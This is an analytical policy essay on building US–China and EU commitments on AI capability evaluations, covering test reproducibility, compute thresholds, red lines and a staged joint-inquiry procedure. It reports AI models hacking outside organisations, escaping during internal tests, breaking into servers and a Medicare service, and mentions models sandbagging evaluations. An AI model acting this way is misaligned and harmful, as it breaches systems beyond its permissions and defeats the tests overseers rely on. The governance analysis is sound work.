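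One of those disagreements concerned a result close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the acceleration of its research as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put the central estimate just below 2 but said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company and a well-informed, friendly checker could therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a trigger applied.

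Outside review improved the evidence. A review that METR (2026) published in May found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. At the same time, METR published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Preparing for an outside check can also expose mistakes before the check begins. Anthropic found the fourth of its hacking incidents only after it began assembling transcripts to share with METR and noticed a group that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

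Rival states could adopt, almost unchanged, the term that allows METR to say whether the company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. If a joint inspection report included the same statement, governments without access to the evidence would at least know how much of the conclusion they had to take on trust.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. The claim that a model's overall risk is low is hard to check this way, even for METR. A much narrower claim would be that a model with a given fingerprint scored 38% on a named test, under a published protocol and with an agreed amount of further training. A second state could prove that claim wrong by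 repeating the test and getting 60%.

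## Which commitments could rest on which results

Even if two governments could check a claim as narrow as a 38% score on a named test, they would still have to decide what anyone would have to do if a model scored higher. Companies and governments have already made several promises about dangerous capabilities, but none of them ties an obligation between rival states to a test result.

### What companies and the EU have promised

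At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now called Z.ai. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, so the same model could be within one company's limits and over another's. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China was not among them, and no shared thresholds seem to have followed.

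The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories must run valid, reproducible evaluations that elicit a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could. But the Code uses "reproducible" in the narrow sense of rerunning the same code on the same data, so a company can meet that standard even if no other laboratory tests the model. Signatories also set their own levels of acceptable risk, although the Commission can challenge them.

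Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to test models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of their yearly sales. The Commission first used these powers in response to incidents rather than test scores. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about cases in which their models had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of Euronews reporting, the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

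Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during internal tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether it does. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the Act doesn't cover them, the EU's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, which may be months after its own testers discover a dangerous ability. A treaty would have to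 apply during development to avoid that gap.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put the next round in November.

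Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a threshold for an alert. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of incidents that could threaten national security but did not explain how the system would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel or what either side must do after an alert. The EU Code is much more precise, giving companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

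There seems to be no public record that a separate November round took place. On 10 November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had held technical-level talks but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not named a date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as due that month.

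Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but mentions no military agreement and no mechanism (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The meeting's public results are therefore a shared principle and possibly a rule about military conduct, neither of which needs a capability test. The leaders are due to meet again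 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Evaluation may still enter the talks. Bessent included pre-release checks on advanced models in the expected American agenda, although China's public summary did not list them. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. If they also exchanged transcripts and scaffold code for an old open-weight model, the two countries could begin to measure how much their laboratories' results differ.

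### A ladder of obligations

States could start with a duty to send a message and add heavier duties as their measurements improve. The table lists five obligations, from least to most demanding.

| Obligation | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the other state | Officials' time and a hint about what the model can do | Days or weeks of lost warning | Low: one laboratory's result is enough |
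| Share results and protocol | Exposure of some test methods | The other state cannot judge the danger or prepare for it | Low: the records must be complete, but scores need not agree |
| Allow a joint retest | Weeks of staff time and some risk to the model's security | A weak test goes unchallenged | Moderate: the first result must stand clear of run-to-run noise |
| Require safeguards before release | Delay, lost sales and refusals of legitimate requests | Attackers gain the ability, permanently if the weights are public | High: a second laboratory confirms the score, and the test is a fair guide to the danger |
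| Pause development | Months of lost lead, and perhaps the end of the agreement | Large-scale harm from the model or its successors | Very high, for both kinds of error |

Poor measurement matters less when one kind of error does little harm, because the parties can set the trigger so that most errors are of that kind. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of attacks. The parties could require notification at 30%. Even if a laboratory had not harmonised its methods and its elicitation understated the model's success rate by 10 percentage points, it would score a model at the danger level below 30% only about one time in fifty. Many harmless models would also trigger notifications, which would mean some unnecessary messages.

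A rule that triggers a pause can't avoid the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers, because both could do serious harm. If ten models a year came close to the threshold and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the rule would wrongly stop work about once every two years. Cutting that to once in 30 years would take a guard band of about 5 points for harmonised laboratories and 13 for others. But a wider band would also let more capable models avoid triggering the pause.

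Requiring safeguards also burdens the two countries differently. An American company that sells access to a closed model can add refusals and monitoring, then release it. A Chinese company that publishes its weights cannot rely on either, since users can remove them, so the requirement may amount to a ban on publication. The same rule would therefore burden China much more, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason to demand stronger evidence before it applied.

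### How high each kind of test could go

Cyber evaluations, probably the most reproducible of the three kinds, could support the first three obligations now. A sensible rule would require notification the first time any model completes an attack on an agreed range. The two published counts for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, one success in ten and three in ten, would then have the same consequence.

Cyber tests could also support a duty to add safeguards, if a second laboratory confirmed the score using an agreed token budget and the simulated network had active defences. A pause would need evidence of how the model performs against hardened targets. That evidence currently comes from tests that only the developer has run and from experts' judgement of what the model found.

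Biology tests could support notification and a limited exchange of results. States could withhold dangerous questions and report the score, the method and the human comparison group. They could jointly rerun a benchmark, but not a laboratory trial, because a trial takes longer than the time between model releases. Even if a second laboratory reproduced a benchmark score, that wouldn't show that the model is dangerous, because nobody knows how much uplift a given score represents.

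For biological safeguards, the parties would do better to drop the trigger, since the existing benchmark threshold no longer separates the leading models. They could instead require the same minimum biology safeguards for every leading model, whatever its score. This would avoid arguments about "cannot rule out", but the parties would still have to decide what open-weight developers must do. They could require these developers to remove hazardous material from the training data, and testers could check this by training the models further.

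Self-replication tests would be a poor basis for a duty to notify if the treaty used the weak definition, because small, freely available models already meet it and notices would be constant and uninformative. A full test like Palisade's, which includes a break-in, would be more useful, especially if the treaty set a success rate at which notification began. Its code is public, so a joint retest would be fairly easy. The treaty could also require safeguards for models that acquire their own computing power as well, but a pause would require a test of whether a model can persist against defenders, and nobody has published such a test.

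### Red lines and slower development

Advocates of red lines first define what states should never allow, and leave the choice of test until later. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so.

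The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced more specific proposals. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception of a system's own developers. Participants at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 called for red lines that outsiders can verify, and for attention to what a system tends to do as well as what it can do.

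These proposals have two advantages over a numerical trigger. The public can understand them, and senior scientists from both countries have signed the same text, which shows that the idea does not come from only one side. Drawing a line before anyone has a model near it also helps, because nobody yet knows whose model will cross it first. But someone must eventually turn the wording into a test. The red line against systems able to copy themselves was arguably crossed within nine months, and governments did not respond, partly because nobody had decided what would count as crossing it.

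Others want to slow the leading developers down without waiting for a particular capability. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, advocates pacing frontier development. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a safety slowdown in September 2026. Amodei also argued that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, so even a supporter of slowing down may accept it only if China slows down too.

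Slower AI development would help with measurement. If leading models improved at half their recent pace, they would advance half as far during a dispute between laboratories. A laboratory trial in biology might finish while its result still applied to current models. The parties could also define the pace by computing power or by a minimum interval between training runs, which inspectors can check more easily than a model's abilities. But a fixed pace delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

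### Two kinds of doubt

Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. They also doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast the abilities of future models or the risks from autonomous systems. They conclude that evaluations are useful but should not be the main way of ensuring safety. METR reached a similar judgement about a real case in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report.

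This objection is strong against any rule that treats a low score as proof of safety. It is weaker against a rule that imposes a duty after a high score, because a confirmed success establishes a lower bound on the model's capability. A low score should therefore leave a state's other duties in place, including incident reporting and repeated testing. Further training can make a low score more informative, but testers can never try every method a future attacker might use.

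Others doubt that either the United States or China would accept a binding trigger, however good the test. Recent events support this doubt. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, Washington had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Xi has called for shared rules and technical standards, but Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A trigger set at the level of the most advanced models would restrict American companies first, while one that covered open-weight models would affect Chinese companies most.

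Even the incident channel may achieve less than hoped. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks a notification system is achievable but would do little to reduce competition. He also points out that the plan leaves out private companies, which would usually be the first to know of an incident.

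Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University gives the best reason for starting with a notification system. He argues that it does not require strategic trust, only an acceptance that both sides are vulnerable. His argument weakens as the obligations get heavier. If the commitment is to pause, each state has to trust that the other has stopped too.

### Computing power, incidents and expert judgement

A capability score isn't the only possible trigger. The AI Act already uses training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

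training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, the model that three governments tested in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who knows the two inputs will get the same answer, whereas the governments' scores for this model on one reading test differed by more than 9 points. Before a training run starts, developers also know roughly how much compute it will use, so a compute threshold can trigger a commitment before the model gains a dangerous ability.

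However, compute is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. A model with 27 billion parameters would stay below 10²⁵ operations unless its developer trained it on more than about 60 trillion tokens. In Palisade's tests, a Qwen model of that size broke into servers and spread across several countries. Compute thresholds also don't account for gains from better scaffolds and larger token budgets. Nor do they account for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, because the small model's total excludes the computing used to train the larger one. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, an accusation China called groundless, so the two countries would probably argue over whose computing to count.

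Real incidents are better evidence than benchmark results of what a model can do against live systems. The Hugging Face break-in, which Lim and Kok attribute to a swarm of 700 agents, involved a real company with real defences and did not depend on anyone's choice of benchmark. But a commitment triggered by an incident takes effect only after something has gone wrong, which is why Abiri wants the next US–China talks to cover what developers must do before release.

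A commitment triggered by incidents also depends on someone noticing and reporting them. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, but the government did not learn of this until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). If a report automatically brought a penalty, companies would have more reason to stay silent. Without agreed criteria, a government might also mistake an accident for an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche gives this risk as a reason for the two countries to agree in advance on what deserves an alert.

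An expert panel could weigh evidence that no formula covers, such as a model failing ExploitGym but breaking into a company during the attempt, or a biology score coming from an unreliable grader. But experts can be wrong, as the forecasters of Active Site's biology trial were. Two panels might also disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over an early-warning threshold. Panel members appointed by rival governments would also face pressure to favour their own side.

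These triggers tend to fail in different circumstances. A small model trained by distillation can fall below a compute threshold but still do well on a hacking test. If a model sandbags, deliberately doing poorly on the test, its training compute can still exceed the threshold. An agreement that used compute thresholds, test results and incidents as triggers would be harder to evade than one that relied on only one of them.

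### Using an evaluation to open an inquiry

In a mixed design, a test result would trigger a joint inquiry rather than an automatic penalty. The time limits below are illustrative.

1. **Registration.** A state tells the other when one of its developers starts a training run above an agreed amount of compute.
2. **Warning.** If an approved laboratory reports a score above a low warning level, or a listed incident occurs, the developer's state notifies the other within five days.
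3. **Disclosure.** Within two weeks, it hands over the protocol, token budget and scores, and says what it has withheld.
4. **Retest.** Within three more weeks, one laboratory from each country tests the model. Training and existing uses can continue, but the developer may not publish the weights, because nobody could reverse that step.
5. **Findings.** Within a further two weeks, a panel with members from both countries and from neutral ones reads the transcripts and reports what the model can do. Members who disagree explain why.
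6. **Consequences.** Safeguards agreed in advance apply if the panel's majority finds that the model probably has the dangerous ability, or if its owner refused the retest. A pause requires a separate decision by both governments.

The warning level can be low because a false alarm leads only to an inquiry. If the first test wrongly flags one in five models just below the danger level, and the retest wrongly confirms one in twenty of those, only about one in a hundred such models would face unnecessary safeguards, provided the errors were independent. But a fault in the shared tasks would mislead both laboratories, so the panel has to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

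Claude Mythos Preview shows how this might have worked. Under a rule based on the first complete attack, AISI's results for either of the model's two checkpoints would have opened an inquiry, so the parties could have acted without first deciding which checkpoint the threshold applied to. The inquiry would have taken about eight weeks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, first completed the same attack about three months after Mythos Preview did, so the parties would have had a few weeks after the inquiry to protect important networks.

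A state could abuse the procedure by opening one inquiry after another to learn about its rival's models. A yearly limit on inquiries would help, as would the rule that training continues during an inquiry. A model's owner could also stall by blocking the retest, so the safeguards apply automatically if it does. Even with these rules, a rival would learn something about what is possible from every inquiry, and a government might rather break the agreement than reveal a major advance.

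Advocates of red lines could fairly object that the design lets two governments decide whether to pause when both may want to continue. An automatic pause would remove that choice, but it would also let one faulty test stop a country's most important AI project. One compromise would make a short pause automatic only when two different kinds of evidence support it, such as a confirmed score on a defended range and a serious incident involving the same model. OpenAI halted some of its work in August 2026 after a similar combination, although it made that decision alone.
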